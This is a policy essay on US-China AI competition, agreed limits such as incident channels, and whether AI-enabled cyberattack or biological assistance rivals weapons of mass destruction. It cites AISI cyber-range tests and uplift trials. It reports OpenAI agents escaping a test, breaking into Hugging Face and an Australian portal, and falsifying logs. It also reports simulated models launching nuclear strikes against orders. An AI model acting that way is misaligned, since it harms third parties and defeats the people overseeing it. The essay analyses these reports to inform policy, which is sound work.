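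Other strategists would rely mainly on defence. They regard constant intrusion as unavoidable and would invest in systems that can absorb an attack and recover quickly, for example by keeping secure backups and isolating critical networks, so that any attacker gains less. This avoids a serious problem with persistent engagement. As the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) describes, the tools and operations that a state uses for forward defence often look the same as preparations for an attack. A Chinese engineer who finds American code in a power station cannot tell whether it is there to monitor hackers or to cut the power.

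The Stimson Center, like Hurel and Mott, thinks that defence alone imposes too few consequences on attackers. Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in governments punishing people who attack its products, funded both studies. The criticism is still reasonable where a determined state can keep trying until it succeeds. It is weaker where AI makes repairs easy, because each failed attempt then does the defender little harm.

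### What carries over from cyberweapons to AI

A government can parade a missile, but if it demonstrates a cyberweapon, the victim learns about the flaw and repairs it. This makes cyberweapons poor instruments for making threats, which is one reason strategists turned to continuous competition. Demonstrating an attack devised by an AI model also reveals the flaw it exploits, but a state can then use the model to look for another. By May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, industry and government regarded Anthropic's Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, and this publicity did nothing to reduce its abilities. States can therefore threaten with AI more easily than with older cyberweapons, which somewhat weakens the case against deterrence for AI.

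A patch can make a cyberweapon useless overnight, but an AI model loses its advantage over months, as rivals build better models and defenders use similar ones.

The problem of uncertain effects in cyber operations applies almost completely to offensive AI. Attackers rarely have a full map of the network they are entering, and the damage may spread to systems they never meant to touch. With AI agents, attackers may also be unsure how the weapon itself will behave. According to Global Times, OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A government that sent such agents against its rivals every day could easily hit a neutral company, and the victim would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

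AI also depends on advanced chips more than malware ever did, so states can compete by denying each other chips, an option that the cyber strategists of 2018 had little reason to consider. This strengthens the case for superiority while the most dangerous capabilities require the newest models, but much less once older models can provide them.

The theory does not extend to biological or chemical weapons. Its first premise is that networks keep rivals in constant contact, but a public health agency has no such contact with someone growing a pathogen in a private laboratory. The agency cannot disrupt the operation until it finds the laboratory. The theory's remaining advice, to keep a lead, does little to stop a terrorist who can manage with an older AI model.

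## The case for limits agreed between rival states

Rivals can compete and still agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963 because an accident or a misread signal could destroy either of them, no matter who was ahead. They still went on building missiles for decades. Advocates of agreed limits on AI think the United States and China are in a similar position. Most don't expect the competition to end, and they don't think the two governments have to trust each other before agreeing to limits.

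### How both sides can lose

The most concrete shared danger is an accident that looks like an attack. VOA reports that the nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also falsified logs to hide the intrusion. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect Washington. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have found American software hiding its intrusion and had good reason to doubt that it was an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at a Beijing university, has warned that governments could easily mistake such incidents for intentional escalation.

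Surprise is dangerous for a similar reason, because a government that suddenly learns of a rival's breakthrough may resort to sabotage out of fear.

Armies could also lose control of their own systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in a simulation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found cases in which a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders. These were simulations, and developers have since replaced the models. But a military that gave such a system real authority to act faster would endanger itself as well as its enemy.

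The United States and China also both lose if small groups obtain weapons that only states used to have. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the purpose of talks with China, telling CNBC they would help keep AI models from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor.

All this gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but whether it is reason enough depends on what they have to give up.

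### Five kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What each side gives up | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Some secrecy about its companies' failures | Help in telling accidents from attacks |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Secrecy about the timing and scale of its projects | Fewer surprises |
| Bans on particular uses or targets | A military option | Assurance that its rival has renounced the same option |
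| Caps on capability | Stronger models, for as long as the cap lasts | Time to test existing models and repair vulnerable systems |
| A ban on superintelligence | A chance of decisive superiority | Protection from a system that nobody may be able to control |

**Notice of incidents.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a notice would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more notices, and each would reveal something about how a company had lost control of its agents. Chan's would leave out small intrusions, which a suspicious government could easily mistake for spying. Triolo adds that both governments would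 first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

A notice also has to be believable. An analyst at Counterpoint Research points out in Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块* that it is often hard to judge quickly whether a state, an individual or a malfunction caused an incident. The sender usually knows more than the victim, so a prompt notice helps. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the same channel to call it an accident. An innocent government might have to share the agent's logs to be believed, and these could contain information it wants to keep secret.

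An agreement to declare training runs would require each government to tell the other before a company began training a model above an agreed size. A 1988 agreement similarly required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Fujimoto and Benz cite a looser proposal from 2020, in which Michael Horowitz and colleagues asked the leading AI countries to share more about their research on military AI.

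Countries would give away more by announcing AI training runs than they did by announcing missile launches. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch anyway, whereas a country may hope to keep a training run secret. A rival considering sabotage could also use the announcement to time its attack. The announcement would not cover improvements a developer made after the main training run.

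**Bans on uses or targets.** The United States and China made one promise of this kind in Lima in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. It probably required neither country to give up anything it wanted, yet Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that it took more than a year to negotiate. A promise that required real concessions would presumably take longer.

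Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, would ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. Nye's idea of a taboo on attacking power grids in peacetime is more relevant to AI-assisted hacking. A state that accepted the taboo would give up the option of blacking out its rival's cities, and would arguably have to remove any code it had already hidden in the rival's grid.

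*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged officials to discuss slowing development of the most advanced models. The 2023 proposal by OpenAI's leaders for an international inspection agency also comes close to a cap on capability, because the agency could restrict deployment of models above a high threshold.

Negotiators would have trouble deciding where to set the cap. If they set it at the level of the best American model, China could catch up and the United States would lose its lead. If both countries slowed down in proportion, China would be agreeing to stay second. Chinese commentators already make a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is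 so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

**A ban on superintelligence.** The most demanding proposal comes from Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. In the online magazine Persuasion, he calls for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. Countries that joined would prevent its development on their own territory and respond to a non-member's attempt to build it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Supporters of a prohibition include Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti thinks governments have to act soon, because better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence projects too small to monitor within a few years.

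Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a system that could overpower every government. This is a very good argument if superintelligence is uncontrollable, because no country would then gain by building it first. But a government that believed it could control the system would still see an advantage in getting there first. Miotti cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent, but it is a weak precedent because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, while his ban would also bind the countries leading in AI.

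A treaty banning superintelligence would also have to define it before anyone has built it. The treaty would need a measurable proxy, perhaps a threshold for the computing used in training, like the one in the 2025 US export control. Too low a threshold would block useful commercial models, while developers might stay under a high one and still reach superintelligence through better algorithms.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

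So far the two governments have tried only the least demanding of these measures. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society reports that the channel did not continue after the American administration changed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

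This time the United States and China attached their AI dialogue to their trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead both sets of talks, and they held the first AI session in September, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry. They are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI safety.

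The White House announced the results of the September summit in a fact sheet late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes its two main commitments: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same measures the next day, but called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

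The difference in wording is smaller than it looks, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the systems that Miotti wants to ban. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, though Xinhua didn't use it. A more serious problem is that, as Berkowitz notes, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

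Neither government treated the agreement as a truce. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On the day the summit ended, four senators from both parties introduced a bill to keep certain Chinese-made components for AI data centres out of sensitive government systems, Lianhe Zaobao reports.

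Bessent gave more detail on the plan in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, which would go beyond reporting accidents after they happen. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

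Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He promised "joint guardrails" the next day, back in Washington. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further information about what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

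Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that somebody switches the system on.

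These results are modest, as were expectations. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Experts told VOA that just exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices in November would count as a success.

### China's position

China officially prefers a global system to a bilateral one. On 28 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether it was changing its position, since the new channel looked closer to the narrow approach Washington prefers than to the broad multilateral cooperation China had favoured. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for a fair system of AI governance, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. The exchange appears in Sputnik's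 *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

Xi's own statements focus on human control. He told Trump in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that they should work together to prevent its misuse, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again called for AI to stay under human control. In these remarks, he did not name any capability that China would give up.

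The preference for the UN makes sense for the country in second place, which can expect more influence there than in talks with a stronger rival. It also conflicts with American policy. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). His promise of guardrails with Xi is consistent with that position because it involves no international body.

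Some Chinese experts are closer to Bessent than to their foreign ministry. One scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, parallel exercises and communication about incidents. Others doubt American motives. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. The new American chip rule fits that description well. Washington announced it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it.

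### When a leader would refuse

A leading country has more to lose from most limits. Let $V$ be the value it places on staying ahead and $D$ the damage it would suffer in a shared disaster. If a limit lowers its chance of staying ahead by $a$ and the chance of disaster by $r$, the leader should accept only if

$$rD > aV$$

As an invented example, suppose staying ahead is worth $V = 100$ to the leader and a disaster would do it $D = 1{,}000$ of harm. A cap that lowers the leader's chance of staying ahead by 30 percentage points is worth accepting only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than 3 points. An incident channel that lowers that chance by only 1 point has to lower the risk by more than 0.1 points. The leader can therefore sensibly accept a channel and refuse a cap.

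Even a channel may look like a bad deal to a leader that expects to stay ahead permanently. The more advanced country will usually meet a new danger first, so it will send most of the warnings, and each one may tell its rival something about its newest models. If the lead might change hands, the leader can expect useful warnings in return one day. With a permanent lead, it mostly helps the laggard. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of all warnings come from the rival, that receiving one is worth $b$ and that sending one costs $c$. The exchange benefits the leader only if

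$$sb > (1 - s)c$$

If $b$ is 40 and $c$ is 10, the rival has to send more than 20% of the warnings.

Advocates have a good answer for accidents, because the less advanced country can have them too. A careless laboratory with an older model could still shut down a foreign hospital, so $s$ may be quite high even if the lead never changes hands. Sending a warning can also help the sender. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington would want Beijing to believe that nobody had ordered it. If the leading country has more agents in use, it may need a warning channel more than its rival.

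This answer is weaker for caps, which take away part of the leader's advantage whether or not an accident ever happens. Advocates of caps have to argue that the danger is very large or that the lead won't last. Nuclear history offers a warning that leads can be short-lived. Around 1970 the United States led in fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile, and it did not press hard for a ban. The Soviet Union deployed the same technology a few years later on larger missiles, which Americans came to see as a serious threat to their own. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

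A shrinking lead does not guarantee agreement, because the trailing state can also refuse. McGuire says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A country that expects to take the lead soon has little reason to accept limits. Both sides are most likely to want limits if they fear the technology more than they fear each other, or if each expects the race to end roughly level.

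Trump's change of tone offers a little evidence that fear can make a leader more open to joint guardrails. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 20 November he was promising joint ones, although he still described AI as a race to be won. Between those dates, KJZZ reports, growing technology outages in the United States led him to replace the White House cyber director. The outages may have made shared dangers seem more urgent to him even though he still thought his country was ahead. But the guardrails are undefined and he has not had to give anything up for them so far, so his promise doesn't show that he would accept a limit that reduced the American lead.

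## Is the harm comparable to that of a weapon of mass destruction?

How much a leading country should give up for an agreed limit depends on how much damage a shared disaster could do, and so does the case for a WMD label. The UN's 1948 definition requires a comparable destructive effect but gives no way to measure one. Four tests cover most of what people mean by the comparison:

- Scale: how many people an attack could kill, or how much it could destroy.
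- Speed: whether the harm comes faster than anyone can respond.
- Reliability: whether the weapon works when and where the attacker wants.
- Difficulty of defence: whether targets can protect themselves at a bearable cost.

Nuclear weapons pass all four tests. The other weapons on the UN list don't, because a pathogen may take weeks to spread and is hard to aim, and a gas mask protects soldiers from many chemical attacks. A new weapon therefore needn't pass every test to count as a WMD, but it must be able to cause harm on a large scale. Outside American criminal law, a weapon that killed three people would not be called a WMD, however quickly and reliably it worked.

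### What AI models can do to a computer network

The best public evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

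AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that includes the computers controlling industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure shows little about whether it could attack the equipment.

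A later version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But neither range had defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. They also began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

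AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy". It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security and automated protection on individual machines. AISI had planted flaws in the earlier ranges for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no planned way in. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

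| Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
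| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost \$168, far less than a human tester charges for a day. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about \$50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The article also reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

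The test still made some things too easy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, one standard password protection didn't work in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

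The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a human partner could improve them. That is right about the models' skill, but a real attack might succeed less often, because a security team could notice the intruder during those 15 hours and disconnect it.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, drew a similar distinction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many real networks are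 less secure than the simulated one.

These results are strong evidence of speed and some evidence of reliability. They provide very little evidence about scale, because the models' task was to gain control of a company's computers, and losing that control may cost the company a lot of money without hurting anyone.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI sorts its models by their most dangerous capabilities, and "Critical" is the highest level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

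OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra* (2026). AISI's December test independently supports part of that judgment because the model, given only an objective, worked out new techniques to reach it, although the target was a simulation.

Neither route to Critical includes deaths or damage as a criterion. A model could qualify by breaking into well-protected systems whose loss would kill nobody, while a much weaker model could endanger patients by breaking into a hospital that still uses default passwords. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. No company would sell a nerve agent to the public, whatever the safeguards. OpenAI evidently regards Critical as a level of skill that calls for stronger safeguards, and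 a government shouldn't treat it as a finding that the model is a WMD.

### The damage that cyberattacks have done

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked organisations in Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that permanently scrambled data. It spread around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the drug maker Merck lost production of a vaccine. The White House estimated the total damage at about \$10 billion, which makes NotPetya probably the most expensive cyberattack so far.

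NotPetya meets the speed criterion, but it was unreliable as a weapon because it also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. Defence was also possible, because three months before the attack Microsoft had published a patch for one of the main flaws that NotPetya exploited.

Whether the harm is comparable in scale depends on whether financial losses can be weighed against deaths. In 2017, American regulators valued preventing one death at roughly \$10 million. By that standard, NotPetya's roughly \$10 billion in damage was equivalent to 1,000 deaths, compared with the 13 people killed in the Tokyo sarin attack. But nobody has shown that NotPetya killed anyone, and most people would not equate the cost of rebuilding a shipping company's computers with mass killing.

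Cyberattacks can kill indirectly. Researchers led by the health economist Hannah Neprash estimated that attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 older patients from 2016 to 2021, mostly by disrupting their care. The harm is serious, but it was spread across many separate attacks.

The most plausible route to mass death is a long blackout, and Hurricane Maria gives a rough idea of the toll. After the storm hit Puerto Rico in 2017, much of the island had no electricity for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated about 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or 0.09% of a population of 3.3 million. At that rate, an attacker would have to cause a similar blackout for about 55 million people to kill 50,000, the threshold Garwin mentioned. The death rate from a cyberattack would probably be lower, since the hurricane also destroyed houses and blocked roads,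 though a blackout in a very cold winter could be worse.

A cyberattack could therefore reach the scale of a WMD, but only by keeping the power off across something like the whole of England for months. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power for hours. Keeping it off for months would require damaging equipment or repeatedly defeating the engineers trying to restore power, and none of AISI's tests comes close to measuring the ability to do this.

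### Whether AI-enabled cyberattack now rivals physical force

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written for a conference at MIT and Harvard, argues that AI is removing the limits that have made cyberattacks disappointing as weapons. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022 did limited damage, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly. Cyberattacks have helped only armies that were already much stronger than their enemies.

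The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against each other in cyber operations. A hacker who hurries is more likely to do little damage or to hit the wrong target. A routine update can also remove the attacker's access before they want to use it.

Bahrami and colleagues think these are limits of human hackers rather than of computer networks. An AI system could watch thousands of targets at once, find a new way in whenever an old one closed, and keep attacking while the victim tried to recover. An outage that engineers could normally fix in a day might then last for weeks. The paper proposes comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery.

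A simple model shows why that comparison is useful. Suppose that attackers knock out a working system $a$ times a year, and that its owners could complete $r$ recoveries a year if they did nothing else. Over a long period, the share of time that the system is out of action is

$$\frac{a}{a + r}$$

With one attack a year and a week to recover ($r = 52$), the system is down 2% of the time. If AI raises the number of attacks to 12 a year, downtime rises to 19%. But if the owners also learn to recover in a day ($r = 365$), it falls back to 3%. More frequent attacks could make temporary damage nearly permanent unless recovery also gets faster.

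The evidence that this has begun is thinner. The paper's best cases are attacks on Iran that it attributes to Israel. One disabled about 80% of Iran's petrol stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to strengthen them. The second attack is good evidence that a skilled state can repeat such an attack, but poor evidence about AI agents, because AISI says the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks as late as 2024. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that public sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. Several of them also work for companies that sell AI security products or build offensive AI tools, so they have an interest in the subject being seen as important.

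Rivalling physical force is a lower standard than rivalling a WMD. An air raid on a fuel depot is physical force, but conventional bombers are not WMDs. Even if the paper is entirely right, it supports treating AI-enabled cyberattack as a powerful conventional weapon, not as a WMD.

### Biological and chemical assistance

A biological attack could cause harm on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Covid-19 killed about seven million people by official counts and probably many more, and a pathogen that spreads between people can keep spreading without further action by whoever released it. It is uncertain whether AI models make such an attack more likely.

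The best experiment is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Some were given AI models, while the rest had only the internet. All of them attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

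Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is good evidence that AI didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of their chances, which is within the range Amodei reported from Anthropic's own tests. The participants with AI also did somewhat better on most of the tasks, and they used models from mid-2025 that are now well out of date.

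In June 2026, Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not its higher threshold for novel weapons that could do even more damage. It also warned that without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

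These findings are compatible, because a model may be very useful to a trained team stuck on a technical problem even if it is useless to someone who can't handle a pipette. In 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody, largely because it had grown a strain used in vaccines. A competent adviser might have caught the mistake. But unlike the lone novice in the trial, the cult had money, scientists and its own laboratories.

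In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report on a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then held a workshop on how AI might affect each stage of weapons development over the next five to ten years. They concluded that AI's effect would be evolutionary rather than revolutionary. AI can help directly only where people have turned the relevant knowledge into data or automated the work, and anyone who obtains a dangerous material must still make it into a weapon and deliver it. The study collected opinions rather than measuring what people could do with AI. It also predates the 2026 models, although physical obstacles change more slowly than software.

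The case that AI could enable harm comparable to that of a weapon of mass destruction is weaker for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to bring only incremental gains in chemical weapons. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so an attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people generally needs much more of it and a way to spread it, and a model's advice can't supply either. A chemical attack still counts as a WMD attack however few people it kills, but it counts because it uses a chemical agent, whether or not a model helped.

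AI assistance with biology could therefore pass the scale test by a wide margin, but would probably fail on reliability. That failure is only partly reassuring, because a terrorist group may be satisfied with one success in many attempts, even if a general wants a weapon that works every time.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A capability that helps both sides equally is less dangerous than its test results suggest. In cybersecurity, AI clearly helps defenders to find flaws. Bahrami and colleagues describe a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37% a year earlier. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a copy of its own research platform for flaws, and fixed several real problems. In November OpenAI released a model for this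 work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* calls the model "a major leap", but the company is describing its own product.

Flaws are harder to repair than to find. The systems in the DARPA competition patched only 68% of the planted flaws and failed to repair about a fifth of those they found. Outside the competition, owners also have to test and install each patch, sometimes on machines they can't switch off. Models seem even weaker at watching a network for intruders. SecurityBrief US reports that leading models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders on a new benchmark, although the security company that designed it has an interest in showing that customers need more than a model.

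Bahrami and colleagues give three reasons why attackers gain more than defenders for now: an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to cover all of them, new defensive tools must pass procurement and compliance checks before companies can use them, and institutions haven't settled how to use AI for defence. The second reason seems the most important, because it explains why a defender with an equally good model can still lose.

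AI-driven attacks in 2026 count against a WMD comparison because ordinary precautions could have prevented many of them, and no ordinary precaution protects a city from a nuclear bomb. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous AI tools to break in and disrupt organisations, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and badly protected systems, and did not need new flaws. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack also put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days.

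The overall figures don't yet show a catastrophe either. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC classed 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. It had counted 204 the year before. The fall is weak evidence, because such counts depend on how an agency classifies incidents and the period ended just before Astra's release. NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports that the agency expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

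Defenders will not have long to prepare. AISI estimates that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail the best closed models by four to six months, and Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Under the repair formula used earlier, defenders could fix most flaws in ordinary software in four to six months, but few in industrial equipment. Defenders may therefore have the advantage in browsers and phones, but attackers may have it in power stations, which matter most for a WMD comparison.

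In biology, physical steps slow both attackers and defenders. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, so an AI model that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved almost none of it. Attackers face laboratory obstacles too, but their work is finished once a contagious pathogen is loose, when most of the defenders' work is still to come. Biology therefore favours attackers more than hacking does, provided they can make the pathogen at all.

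### What would settle the question

For hacking, the decisive evidence would come from testing a model on a realistic copy of a regional power system, including its industrial equipment, while engineers and a security team worked to restore power. If the model could repeatedly keep the power off for weeks, the WMD comparison would be sound for that capability. If skilled defenders could normally restore power within days, the comparison would fail, even if the model could take over many company networks. The spread of open-weight models in 2027 will provide a cruder test. A year of wide access with no attack much worse than NotPetya would count against the comparison. It wouldn't refute it, because most attackers want money or secrets, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster without changing their goals.

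For biology, researchers should repeat the novice trial with current models that have had their safeguards removed, and add a group of trained scientists. The tasks would have to remain harmless. To reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the first trial. If AI made either novices or scientists several times more likely to finish, the most capable models would belong under the same controls as other WMD ingredients. If a trial of that size found almost no difference in either group, the argument that a model is a precursor would lose its main premise.

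## What does a weapons label change in law and in state conduct?

A government can call something a weapon of mass destruction without waiting for evidence of that kind. President Trump did so with fentanyl in December 2025. If he or a successor did the same with an AI capability, the label might deter attacks, encourage first strikes against whoever had the capability, or lead states to avoid it.

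### Nuclear threats

Declaratory policy is what a government says in public about when it would use nuclear weapons. American policy once depended on whether a weapon was classed as a WMD. In a 2002 strategy, the Bush administration reserved the right to answer WMD use with "overwhelming force", including "all of our options", which most readers took to include nuclear weapons. If AI-enabled cyberattacks had been classed as WMD at the time, the threat would have covered them too.

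Later administrations tied the threat to an attack's effects. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians, infrastructure, and nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review mentioned "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". With or without a WMD label, a cyberattack that blacked out half the country for a winter would arguably fall under either wording, while one that locked a hospital's records would not.

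A weapons label could still matter in marginal cases. In 2010 the Obama administration promised to hold accountable any state that helped terrorists obtain or use WMD, including by "providing expertise". If AI models counted as WMD, a country whose companies published model weights could be accused of giving terrorists such help.

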